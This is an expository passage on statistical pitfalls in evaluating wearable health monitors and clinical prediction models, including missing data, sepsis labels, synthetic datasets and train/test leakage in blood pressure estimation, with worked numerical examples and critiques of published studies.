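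*Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* analyzed 1,093 Apple Watch ECGs that patients sent in. The watch left 342 (31.3%) unclassified and labeled 119 of those "high heart rate". Experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 of the 119 (57%). Patients were more likely to send abnormal or inconclusive recordings than normal ones, so 31.3% probably overstates the unclassified share among all recordings. Even so, excluding the unclassified ECGs from the analysis would have removed many recordings that showed atrial fibrillation.

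### Reported and effective sensitivity

Suppose 1,000 people wear a monitor and 100 of them have a medical event. Forty of those 100 lack usable data, perhaps because they felt ill and took the device off. The model flags 54 of the other 60 (90%). Among the 900 people without an event, 10% lack usable data, and the model correctly leaves 90% of the rest unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | No usable data | Total |
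|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 54 | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| No event | 81 | 729 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 735 | 130 | 1,000 |

If 100 events occur, 60 of them while usable data is available, and the monitor detects 54 of those 60, a study that analyzes only usable data will report a sensitivity of 90% (54/60). The effective sensitivity, the share of all events that the monitor caught, is 54% (54/100). Both figures are correct, but a patient or hospital deciding whether to rely on the monitor needs the second.

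Effective sensitivity is 54% whatever caused the gaps, but the cause matters for predicting how much better data collection would help. Recovering readings from the 40 people without data would raise sensitivity to 90% if they resemble the other 60, but it could end up anywhere from 54% to 94% if they differ.

Studies should therefore count unusable and inconclusive results, keep them in a separate column, and report accuracy with and without them. Counting them as "not flagged" would raise specificity in this example from 90% to 91%, because 90 people the device never assessed would be counted as true negatives.

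Leaving recordings out of an analysis can substantially change a published result. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a study of the Withings ScanWatch in 262 people. The watch's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 96.3% when the analysis excluded recordings that the software had labeled "noise" or "other", and 77.0% when it included them. Participants can also be missing from an analysis entirely, as happened in Apple's study of hypertension notifications.

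### Ways to handle a gap

The simplest remedy is to carry the last value forward, which assumes that nothing has changed since. That is usually reasonable over a few seconds, but over hours the monitor repeats an old reading while the patient changes, like the blood pressure device with no working sensor. Carrying values forward can also hide the gap. In the study of children with heart disease, a sensor shirt displayed either its last known heart rate or a rate of 70 when it had no reading, so the researchers could not work out how much of its data was missing. A related method draws a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap. It assumes steady change, and it cannot support a live alert because it needs the later reading.

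Statistical imputation estimates a missing value from other data, such as the wearer's usual heart rate at that hour. In multiple imputation, the analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed copy of the data and uses the differences between the results to widen the margin of error. The standard version assumes that data are missing at random. Xu and colleagues excluded one popular form of multiple imputation from their comparison partly because they judged that their data violated this assumption. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) warns that the choice of method can change a study's results, which is a good reason to choose the method before seeing the results.

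A missingness indicator is an extra input that records whether a reading was present. It can be valuable because gaps can be associated with risk. In the table above, 31% of people without usable data had an event, compared with 10% of all wearers. But the indicator is reliable only if the relationship between gaps and events stays the same. If the maker fits a longer-lasting battery, or a hospital tells patients to remove the device at night, a model that learned to treat gaps as a warning will give wrong answers.

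### LSM-2: learning from incomplete days

Another approach is to train a model on incomplete data without filling the gaps first. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, did this with 40 million hours of data from 60,440 people. Each day had 26 measures per minute, derived from five sensors. Training works as follows:

1. The software cuts each measure into ten-minute pieces, which gives 144 × 26 = 3,744 pieces per day.
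2. It marks the pieces that are already missing.
3. It hides some of the pieces that are present, using one of three patterns chosen at random: 80% of individual pieces, half of the time slots across all measures, or half of the measures for the whole day.
4. An encoder turns the visible pieces into a numerical summary, and a decoder uses the summary to reconstruct the day.
5. The training process scores the reconstruction only on the pieces it hid in step 3, because only those have a known true value.

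To predict a condition, the team kept the encoder fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on its summaries.

LSM-2 filled gaps much better than older methods. With 80% of the pieces of data hidden at random, its mean squared error was 0.20, compared with 0.74 for straight-line interpolation and 0.30 for LSM-1, an earlier Google model that needs gaps in its input filled in advance. The gain in recognizing conditions was much smaller. For hypertension, the AUROC was 0.754 for LSM-2 and 0.739 for LSM-1, and LSM-2 was slightly worse at estimating age.

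The team also tested the model with whole sensors removed. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the optical sensor, LSM-2's score for hypertension fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and LSM-1's from 0.64 to 0.57. Without the accelerometer, LSM-2's score for recognizing physical activities fell further, from 0.47 to 0.20.

Removing the night's data lowered the hypertension score by 5%, while removing a daytime period lowered it by an average of 0.4%. Xu and colleagues connect this to medical evidence that night-time signals are informative. However, their night lasted 12 hours and each daytime period only four, which may explain part of the difference. The sample days they display had more gaps between midnight and 6 a.m., when people take their watches off to sleep, so the most useful readings may be the ones most often missing.

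Participants in these tests reported their own hypertension diagnoses, so the labels may be wrong. The researchers also chose which data to remove, so the tests do not show how the model performs when illness causes gaps in the readings.

### OpenMHC: gaps that depend on the reading

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that case. The team released data from 11,894 users of iPhones and Apple Watches and built its own version of LSM-2 because Google had not published the model. Apple's records do not distinguish a still wearer from an unworn watch, so the team assumed the watch was off during any period of more than 30 minutes with no activity or heart-rate data.

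They then hid known readings in six ways, three that imitate equipment faults and three that depend on what the wearer is doing. The scores below show the percentage reduction in error compared with carrying the last value forward, so a negative score means larger errors.

| Hidden data | Straight line | LSM-2 | LSM-2 with seven days of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30-minute pieces | 47 | 81 | 82 |
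| All measures for 30–60 minutes at a time | 57 | 61 | 65 |
| Whole measures for the day | 0 | 87 | 89 |
| Sleep | −4 | 45 | 49 |
| Workouts | 15 | 54 | 56 |
| Heart rate above 160 for at least 5 minutes | −16 | −33 | −23 |

LSM-2 had the best overall score of the single-day methods, 61. But when the gaps fell at heart rates above 160, every method that Schuetz and colleagues tested did worse than carrying the last value forward. In this test, whether a reading is missing depends on its value, which is the third type of missing data. The methods probably failed because models pull their estimates toward ordinary values, while the last reading before the gap was already high. An average across all six tests would hide this failure, even though a heart monitor may be most needed when the heart rate is that high.

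Much of LSM-2's advantage seems to come from its training in reconstructing hidden data. Training an older model, BRITS, in a similar way raised its overall score from 7 to 49. Better gap-filling did not guarantee better detection of disease. Across 12 tasks covering medical conditions and risk, LSM-2 did no better overall than a simple linear model, although the linear model was also given the wearer's age, sex and body mass index.

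Google has since trained a larger model, SensorFM, on data from five million people. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that when they hid 60 minutes of a day, the model still estimated the daily step count with 99.7% accuracy. That is useful for a fitness summary but weak evidence that the model can be relied on for medical alerts, because an hour is only 4% of the day and a daily total can be nearly right even when the reconstructed minutes are wrong.

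### Declining to answer

A device can also withhold a result when its data are poor, as watch ECGs do. This avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, but it relies on someone responding to the missing result. A second attempt may work if the strap was loose, but it will probably fail if the heart rate was too high for the algorithm, and the patient may then need a clinician to read the trace.

Makers can also easily use refusals to inflate reported accuracy. In the worked example, the model missed six of the 60 events with usable data. If the maker adjusted it to refuse those six cases, reported sensitivity would rise from 90% to 100%, but effective sensitivity would stay at 54%.

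## Conditions that vital signs alone cannot tell apart

A monitor can record every reading accurately and without gaps, yet still lack the facts needed for a diagnosis. Fever, exercise, anxiety, dehydration and sepsis can all raise the heart rate to 115 beats per minute. A doctor tells them apart by ordering blood tests and asking what the patient was doing, what hurts, which medicines she takes and what illnesses she has had. Most connected monitors collect none of this information. Imputation cannot supply these missing diagnostic features, because the device has no earlier or later values to work from.

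Sepsis is hard to identify from vital signs alone because its definition depends on other facts. The current definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with worsening organ function. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) explains how hospitals apply it. Hospitals grade six organ systems with the SOFA score, which uses measurements such as bilirubin and creatinine in the blood, urine output and mean arterial pressure. For a patient with no known earlier organ problems, a total of 2 or more counts as organ dysfunction. An infection counts as suspected if someone gave the patient antibiotics and took blood for culture. A wearable might estimate the blood pressure part of the score, but it cannot measure bilirubin and has no record of whether a doctor suspected an infection.

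### The limit on any model

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person has sepsis once the readings are known:

odds after the readings = odds before × (frequency of these readings with sepsis / frequency of these readings without it)

If sepsis and another condition produce the same distribution of recorded values, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every set of readings, so the readings never change the odds of one condition over the other. Any alert rule based on these values will flag the same share of both groups and have an AUROC of 0.5 for telling them apart, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

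In practice, the vital signs of different conditions usually overlap only in part. Suppose heart rates average 110 beats per minute in patients with sepsis and 100 in other feverish patients, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. An alert set at 105 would catch 63% of the sepsis cases and also flag 37% of the others. The AUROC would be 0.68, and no algorithm using only one heart-rate reading per patient could do better.

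A model cannot distinguish two conditions if everything the device records is the same in both, including the order and timing of readings. A runner and a patient with sepsis may have the same pulse at noon, but the runner's accelerometer records her movement, and her pulse falls when she stops. A model that uses motion and the previous hour's readings can tell these two apart quite well. Anxiety, dehydration and early sepsis are much harder to tell apart in people who are sitting still, so the designer may need to add a question for the patient or a blood test.

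### A thousand people with the same readings

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with identical abnormal readings, 100 have sepsis. A model that uses only those readings must classify all 1,000 the same way. Labeling everyone "not sepsis" is 90% accurate but misses every case, while labeling everyone "sepsis" catches every case but raises 900 false alarms.

Now give everyone a blood test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

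| Blood test | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The test splits a group with a 10% risk of sepsis into one with a 47% risk, whom a doctor should see at once, and one with a 2.4% risk. It still misses 20 people with sepsis. Its accuracy is 89%, one point lower than that of the model that never reports sepsis, so choosing between them on accuracy would favor the model that detects no cases.

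The 80% and 90% figures have to hold within this group. A marker of inflammation might separate septic patients from healthy volunteers very well but do much worse in this group, because many of the other 900 patients may have infections or injuries that raise the same marker.

Some engineers are trying to add chemical measurements to wearables. *Advancements in Machine Learning-Assisted Flexible Electronics* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a printed device that measures metabolites as well as temperature and pressure, and that classified sepsis with 84.4% accuracy. The approach is sensible, but the accuracy figure means little without the proportion of sepsis cases in the test. In the group of 1,000 above, never reporting sepsis would give a higher accuracy.

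### Laboratory values and history in real models

Hospital warning scores give some idea of how useful information beyond vital signs is. eCART, made by the American company AgileMD, estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It does not diagnose sepsis or any other cause. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) lists 97 inputs, including vital signs and their trends, laboratory values, age, body mass index, time of day and nurses' records, such as how much oxygen the patient receives and the Braden scale, a rating of the risk of pressure sores.

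The usual comparators are the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up by hand from vital signs and the patient's alertness. NEWS also counts whether the patient is receiving oxygen. Churpek and colleagues tested the scores on 1.8 million past admissions. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores, including the commercial Rothman Index and Epic Deterioration Index, on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system.

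| Score | Inputs | AUROC, Churpek and colleagues | AUROC, Edelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | Vital signs, alertness | 0.704 | 0.757 |
| NEWS | Vital signs, alertness, oxygen use | 0.766 | 0.829 |
| eCARTv2 | Vital signs, laboratory values, age | 0.775 | Not tested |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments | Not tested | 0.808 |
| Rothman Index | Vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments | Not tested | 0.828 |
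| eCARTv5 | 97 inputs, including trends | 0.834 | 0.895 |

eCARTv5 clearly does best, and the gain matters on a ward. At thresholds where eCARTv5 and NEWS each had a sensitivity of about 52%, 17.3% of eCARTv5's high scores preceded a deterioration, against 9.5% for NEWS. Counted by patient, eCARTv5 alerted on 41,540 fewer people and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. (AgileMD employed a member of the research team.)

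Laboratory values do not explain the whole gain. The Rothman and Epic scores also use them, and neither beat NEWS. The earlier version, eCARTv2, used them too, but it combined its inputs with a simpler statistical method and performed only slightly better than NEWS. Churpek and colleagues suggest that the newer version may have improved because of its algorithm, its use of trends or its more recent training data. The newer version's four most important inputs were the highest breathing rate of the past day, the oxygen supplied, the lowest systolic pressure of the past day and the current heart rate, none of which requires a laboratory test.

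Adding inputs to a model also adds data that can be missing. In the largest of the three health systems where Churpek and colleagues tested the models, records often lacked Braden scores and trends in breathing rate. The old eCARTv2 scored slightly higher there than the new version (0.812 against 0.807).

Churpek and colleagues note that doctors tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are already getting worse. A model can therefore also learn from the mere existence of a result that a doctor was worried. This is the same signal that the missingness indicator captures, and it would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone. To measure how much the test values themselves add, researchers would have to train one algorithm twice on the same patients, with and without the results, and preferably order the tests on a fixed schedule.

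According to AgileMD's summary for the FDA, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, eCART uses only data that a health professional has confirmed and ignores readings streaming straight from a monitor. Its results therefore do not carry over to a wearable patch that feeds a model directly. Even with confirmed data, eCART's moderate-risk threshold had a sensitivity of 48.8% and a PPV of 8.9% when AgileMD ran the software on new admissions. The summary also gives an AUROC of 0.836 for patients with sepsis, which measures how well eCART ranks those patients by their risk of getting worse, not whether it recognizes sepsis.

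### Circular labels

All these comparisons depend on a label that comes from outside the model's inputs. Some studies of connected monitors have no such label. They apply a formula to the recorded vital signs, call the result "high risk" or "unstable", and train a model to predict it from the same vital signs. Because this label is circular, a model that scores 99% on it has relearned the formula.

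*IoT‐Based Elderly Health Monitoring System Using Firebase Cloud Computing* (Efendi, Ammarullah and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-cost monitor for older people that measures heart rate, blood oxygen and temperature. The software uses these measurements to class the wearer as "stable" or "not stable", and the best model was 97.3% accurate. That accuracy would be impressive if a doctor had assigned the labels after examining each person. But if the labels were set from the normal ranges of the same three measurements, a few lines of code that checked the ranges would score 100%, and the test would give no evidence about whether anyone was ill.

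Circular labels are harmful because they hide what vital signs miss. In the earlier example, a formula would label all 1,000 people "high risk" because their readings are identical. A model that flags all of them would then score 100% accuracy, although 900 do not have sepsis. A person with early sepsis and normal readings would be labelled "low risk", and a model that gave the same answer would be counted as correct. The researchers therefore could not tell from the model's accuracy that they needed a blood test.

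The problem can be harder to spot in hospital data, where a model may have dozens of inputs. Hagmann and colleagues demonstrated it with records from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They trained a neural network to predict the liver part of the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on bilirubin. A level of up to 1.2 milligrams per deciliter scores 0, a level above that and up to 1.9 scores 1, and higher levels score more. The network had 43 inputs, including bilirubin, and was 97% accurate. When they withheld bilirubin during testing, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the share of true zeros in the data. It had learned almost nothing about the liver beyond the bilirubin thresholds.

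They also propose detecting such labels with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, so an analyst can see what each one contributes.

1. Take the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label, fit models to different combinations of them, and find the simplest combination that fits best.
2. Fit one model with those suspect inputs and one without. If the curves for all the other inputs go flat once the suspects are present, the suspects define the label.

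For the liver score, the model explained 26% of the variation in the label without bilirubin and 100% with it, and the bilirubin curve rose in steps at the official thresholds. The kidney score takes the worse of two grades, one for creatinine and one for urine output. A sum of curves cannot reproduce that exactly, but the fit still rose from 25% to 95%. The procedure also works on a finished product whose code is secret, because the analyst can apply it to the product's predictions instead of the original labels.

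For sepsis itself, the model explained 98% of the variation in the label when it was given whether doctors suspected an infection. Without that information, the SOFA score, white blood cells, cardiac output, sodium and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) together explained only 6%. The patients were unusual in that nearly everyone in intensive care with a suspected infection also had failing organs, so the label amounted to "doctors suspect an infection". If a sepsis model were trained on such data and given antibiotic records, its predictions would mostly reflect what the doctors already thought.

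This way of labeling is normal in sepsis research. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) cites a review of 22 sepsis prediction studies. In 21 of them, the labels came from consensus rules and the datasets included the measurements used in those rules. The criticism is weaker for forecasts. A model that predicts at noon whether the SOFA score will rise by evening cannot apply the formula, because it does not have the evening's blood results. But organ measurements often change slowly, and hospital software often carries old values forward, so the evening score may be largely predictable from the noon values. A forecasting model should at least outperform a rule that assumes nothing will change.

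*Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) avoids circularity by obtaining the label from a measurement that is independent of the inputs. For a wearable, the label could come from a blood test, a diagnosis by a doctor who hasn't seen the device's data, or a later event such as death. eCART's label mostly meets this standard. Death does not depend on a formula, but doctors decide on transfers to intensive care partly by looking at the same vital signs. At four of the seven Yale New Haven campuses, emergency-team nurses were also receiving alerts on their phones, which may have prompted some of the transfers.

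### The labels of a maternal-health dataset

A labeling problem in a public dataset affects everyone who uses the data. *Maternal Health Risk* (Ahmed, 2020) provides one of the better-known collections of vital signs from connected devices, with about 1,000 records from hospitals and clinics in rural Bangladesh. Each record gives a pregnant woman's age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and heart rate, plus a risk level of low, mid or high.

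The dataset's documentation describes the risk level as "Predicted Risk Intensity Level during pregnancy considering the previous attribute," so the label is itself a prediction, apparently made from the other columns. Ahmed's *IoT Based Risk Level Prediction Model for Maternal Health Care* likewise describes a system that analyzes the women's health data and risk factors to identify the risk level. No column records what happened to the woman or the baby. Without the exact rule, nobody can be sure that the label was derived entirely from the other columns, and a clinician may have had some part in it. Even so, a model that predicts the label well has only matched an earlier assessment of risk, which does not show that it can find women who will have a seizure or a hemorrhage.

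The records have other problems. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings among 1,014 records, so a random split is likely to put copies of the same record in both the training and test data. *Improving prediction of maternal health risks using PCA features and TreeNet model* reports ages from 10 to 70, which raises doubts about whether all the records come from pregnant women. Researchers still train classifiers on this dataset. *Maternal Health Risk Detection*, for example, does so and presents the method as an advance for midwifery.

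Some datasets of vital signs have labels that describe network security rather than health. WUSTL-EHMS-2020, from Washington University in St. Louis, has 16,318 samples with eight body measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and each sample is labeled "normal" or "attack". *ACGAN for Addressing the Security Challenges in IoT-Based Healthcare System* (Baniya, 2024) makes clear that "attack" means someone was interfering with the network. A patient with sepsis on a secure network would count as "normal", so a high score on this dataset is evidence about intrusion detection.

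### A generator for 28 conditions

Real datasets that combine sensor readings, symptoms and confirmed diagnoses are scarce, and privacy rules make them hard to share. *Development of an Evidence-Based Synthetic Dataset for AI-Driven Multi-Condition Health Screening* (2026), a preprint posted in July, tries to fill this gap with synthetic patient records. It draws on clinical guidelines and published research to describe 28 conditions by their sensor thresholds, typical symptoms, effects of age and sex, confounders and exceptions. A program based on these descriptions generated 200,000 records.

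The most useful part of the work is the analysis that precedes the generator. The researchers measured how much the conditions' features overlap and looked for the smallest set of features that distinguishes the conditions within each similar group. This addresses the missing-feature problem by showing designers what the app has to ask about. For example, two conditions may have the same sensor profile and differ only in a cough or a recent change of medicine. A doctor can check the list of features against experience without running a model. However, the list's accuracy depends on the literature behind it, and textbook descriptions tend to be simpler than real cases.

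A random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, was then trained to identify the condition and reached a macro-F1 of 0.936. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. It is a better choice than accuracy because rare conditions count as much as common ones. In the example of the 1,000 people, never reporting sepsis gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, and the blood test gives 0.76. The model also scored 0.993 on a broader screening outcome and failed to escalate fewer than 0.5% of the most severe cases.

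The paper's conclusion that the model can learn the clinical structure encoded in the synthetic data is fair. But the score does not measure how often the model would be right about real patients, because the generator's designers chose how much the conditions overlap. Suppose a generator gives a certain symptom to 80% of people with condition A and 10% of people with condition B. With equal numbers of each, a model that relies only on that symptom will be 85% accurate on the synthetic records. If the true figures are 50% and 40%, it will be 55% accurate in a clinic. The synthetic test would still give 85%, however many records the generator produced.

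The model could be retrained on the same dataset without the symptoms and personal details. The drop in its score would be an estimate of how much performance a sensor-only device loses, at least under the study's assumptions. A large drop would be a good argument against selling a watch as a detector of all 28 conditions.

Other synthetic datasets contain much less data. *Remote Health Monitoring and Fall Detection in Elderly People* (Islam, 2026) has 612 simulated records from 17 invented subjects, with labels that include hypertension and hypotension (low blood pressure). The description lists heart rate, oxygen, temperature and motion among the measurements, but not blood pressure. A model could learn to predict the hypertension label from these records only through whatever link the simulation creates between that label and the other signals.

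### The case for synthetic data

Synthetic data are still useful. A team can share synthetic records freely without exposing a patient, and use them to build and debug a system before an ethics committee has approved access to real ones. It can also generate thousands of examples of a rare emergency, or of awkward inputs such as a detached sensor or a temperature in the wrong unit, and check that the software responds safely. Synthetic data are also good for testing methods, because the programmer knows the truth behind every record. For example, a team could plant a circular label and check whether the procedure of Hagmann and colleagues finds it.

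Synthetic records can also help with training when real cases are few. Baniya generated extra "attack" samples because only 12.54% of the originals belonged to that class. This can stop a model from becoming biased toward the common class, but 10,000 synthetic records generated from 400 patients provide no evidence beyond those 400, and they reproduce any errors in the original labels. The test set should therefore contain only records from real people, with diagnoses from a source other than the device.

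Failure on synthetic data is more informative than success. If a model cannot recover rules its developers wrote, even from clean records without errors caused by loose straps, it is unlikely to work on patients' data. Success only justifies testing the model on real data.

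## Leakage between training and test data, and testing at new sites

Developers normally train a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on another. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The measured accuracy then overstates how well the model will do on new data, even if the data come from real patients.

Sensor data leak easily between training and test sets because each person supplies many windows. If the developer shuffles the windows before dividing them, the same people appear in both sets.

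### Fifty people and 5,000 windows

Suppose 50 people each contribute 100 PPG windows, and a reference device measures the systolic pressure for each window. The average pressure is 125 mmHg. Usual pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each person's pressure varies around their usual value with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg.

A developer shuffles the 5,000 windows and trains on 80% of them, so each person has about 80 windows in training and 20 in the test. The shape of a PPG wave depends on the wearer's arteries and skin, so a large model can learn to identify the wearer and return that person's average pressure. This model does not track any change in a person's blood pressure, but its errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, well within the 8 mmHg limit of Criterion 1, and its correlation with the reference is about 0.95.

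If the developer instead trains on 40 people and tests on the other 10, the model has not learned the usual pressures of the people it is tested on. Without any other skill, it can do no better than predict 125 mmHg for everyone, which gives errors with a standard deviation of √(15² + 5²) = 15.8 mmHg.

| Split | Training data | Test data | Model's answer | Standard deviation of error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
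| By window | 4,000 windows from 50 people | 1,000 windows from the same 50 people | The wearer's usual pressure | 5.0 |
| By person | 4,000 windows from 40 people | 1,000 windows from 10 other people | The average of the training group | 15.8 |

A new customer would get the same poor readings from either model. Only the second test would warn the developer.

### Blood pressure benchmarks with and without leakage

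Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, measured the effect of leakage on a published network called PPG2ABP. The hospital recordings were about six minutes long, and the software cut them into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by five seconds. With a split by patient, the standard deviation of the systolic error was 23.1 mmHg. Shuffling whole recordings, so that one patient could have recordings in both the training and test data, reduced it to 16.2 mmHg. Shuffling the overlapping windows reduced it to 8.01 mmHg, almost exactly the limit in the standard.

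González, Hsieh and Chen (2023), in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, compared 11 models on four public datasets. They divided each model's average error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average pressure in the training data. Without leakage, the best model's error for systolic pressure on each dataset was 80% to 94% of the baseline error. With leakage, some of these ratios fell below 60% on the two datasets with long runs of consecutive windows.

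The naive guess also makes datasets easier to compare. Relative to that guess, one model did slightly worse on a mostly healthy group (93% of the naive guess's error) than on intensive-care patients (89%). Its average error was lower in the healthy group, at 11.5 mmHg against 15.6 mmHg, but that group's pressures also varied less.

The best evidence that models memorize patients comes from comparing networks of different sizes. Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, retrained two published networks alongside smaller versions of each. The large networks were more accurate than the small ones by 2.4 and 3.8 mmHg when the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, but slightly less accurate when the test patients were new. If the large networks had learned something more general about blood pressure, they should have done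 better on new patients too.

Windows that don't overlap can also be near-duplicates. In one patient's data, Fritzsche and Senner found that systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 0.76 mmHg within a 30-second segment, compared with 14.5 mmHg across the patient's 30 segments. If a model trains on one window from a segment, the pressure value for that window is nearly correct for the rest of the segment.

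Some researchers still divide overlapping signal windows at random between training and test sets. *From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge*, published in April 2026, randomly assigned 70% of its 129,276 windows to training and 30% to testing, although each window overlapped the next by 75%. The paper describes a precaution against identical segments, but adjacent windows can share three-quarters of their signal without being identical. About 91% of test windows in such a split have at least one adjacent window in training. The data came from a popular public collection that has no patient identifiers, which makes it difficult to split by person. *ExpertoRhythm* (2026) used the same collection but kept neighboring records together, on the basis that each patient's records are stored in one block.

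Leakage can also inflate results for blood glucose estimation. Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, rebuilt five published methods from their written descriptions and tested them on surgical patients. All the windows from the same 16-minute stretch carried the same laboratory result, so shuffling the windows put identical glucose values in the training and test data. R² is the share of the variation in glucose that a model explains, and it is zero for a model that always guesses the average. The best model's R² fell from 0.60 with shuffled windows to −0.04 on new people.

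The Clarke error grid, a common clinical measure, did not reveal this failure. It sorts glucose readings by the harm they could cause, and its two best zones count as acceptable. On new people, 97% of the failed model's readings fell in those zones, as did 97% of the readings from a constant guess. Most patients had glucose levels close enough to the average for both sets of readings to look safe.

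Low accuracy without leakage does not prove that blood pressure cannot be estimated from PPG signals. However, Mehta and colleagues found that 33% of two-second windows had a counterpart from the same patient with a nearly identical PPG signal but a clearly different systolic pressure. For heart rate, the figure was under 1%. They suggest that either the PPG signal lacks the necessary information or current sensors are too noisy to capture it.

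### Calibration readings and time order

Even when the training and test data come from different people, calibration can leak information about the test subjects' blood pressure. Mehta and colleagues tried a method that averaged the true pressures in a recording's first three windows and predicted that average for the rest of the recording. Its errors had a standard deviation of 8.6 mmHg, compared with 9.8 mmHg for a neural network corrected with one true reading. The constant prediction had less variable errors because blood pressure rarely changes much in six minutes. The test should therefore last as long as the interval between calibrations, as in the FDA's stability test.

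*Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) describes a subtler case of leakage. Some models predict the change in pressure since calibration, which is about zero for the calibration reading itself. If the data include a column that marks calibration readings, the model can learn to predict zero for every marked reading. If a fifth of the test readings are calibrations and the average error on the others is 10 mmHg, the reported average error will then be 8 mmHg. Removing the calibration readings from the test data fixes this.

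Splitting data without regard to time order can also cause leakage. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 120 mmHg at 10:00 and 130 at 10:10, and both readings are in the training data. A model that can place the 10:05 test window between them can predict 125. A live monitor could not do this at 10:05, because the later reading would not exist yet.

*Personalized and Explainable Blood Pressure Estimation from PPG via Hybrid CNN–Morphological Features* (2026) reduces leakage by dividing recordings into consecutive blocks with buffers between them, which keeps near-duplicates apart. But in ordinary block-by-block testing, a model tested on an earlier block has still trained on later ones. *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation* (2026), working with recordings of chest vibrations, adapts its model to the opening part of a session and tests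 it only on the rest, which is closer to live use.

Researchers disagree about whether having the same person's data in both the training and test sets always counts as leakage. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* applies the term only when the data come from the same 24 hours. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the researchers claim, and defends a within-person split because it makes no claim about new users. That defense is fair for comparing models, but results from such a split would not support selling the ring to anyone outside the study.

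The split should therefore follow from the claim.

| Claim | Data available to the model | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a new user without set-up | Other people's data | Everything from the new user |
| Works for a new user after a cuff reading | Other people's data and that one reading | The new user's later readings, for the whole calibration period |
| Works for someone whose data trained it | That person's earlier days | The same person's later days |
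| Works at a new hospital | Data from other hospitals | Everything from the new hospital |

*Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* reports results for both new users and calibrated users, which is good practice. However, the test on calibrated users probably overstates the sock's accuracy, because it divides windows between training and test sets without ensuring that the training windows come first.

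### Preparing the data before the split

Leakage can also happen before training begins. If developers use the whole dataset to rescale signals, choose inputs or set quality thresholds, the test data influence the model. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026) advise in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* that each of these steps should use the training data alone. Developers should also keep test data out of the stage in which large models first learn from unlabeled recordings. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) excludes everyone in that first stage from all later tests.

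Resampling can do much more damage than rescaling. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, examined a model that reportedly identified heart disease with 99% accuracy. Its data came from a US health survey, but the same resampling mistake is easy to make with sensor data.

Only about 8% of the 306,939 survey records were positive for heart disease. The original team balanced the data with SMOTE-ENN, which creates artificial positive records by blending similar real ones, then deletes records whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbors. The team then split the resulting 472,485 records into training and test sets, so an artificial record in the training set could be a blend of two real records in the test set. The best model classified each record by its two nearest neighbors,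 a method that benefits strongly from near-copies of test records in the training data.

Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the analysis and then repeated it with the split first.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Rebuilt, resampling before the split | Split first, resampling only the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% |
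| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% |

The comment makes a convincing case that the 99% was not a fair estimate, but leakage may not explain the whole drop, because resampling before the split also changes the test data by adding positive records and deleting ones that are hard to classify. Accuracy is as misleading here as in the sepsis example, since a model that never reported heart disease would score about 92% on the original survey, better than any model in the last column. The journal published a reply to the comment two days later.

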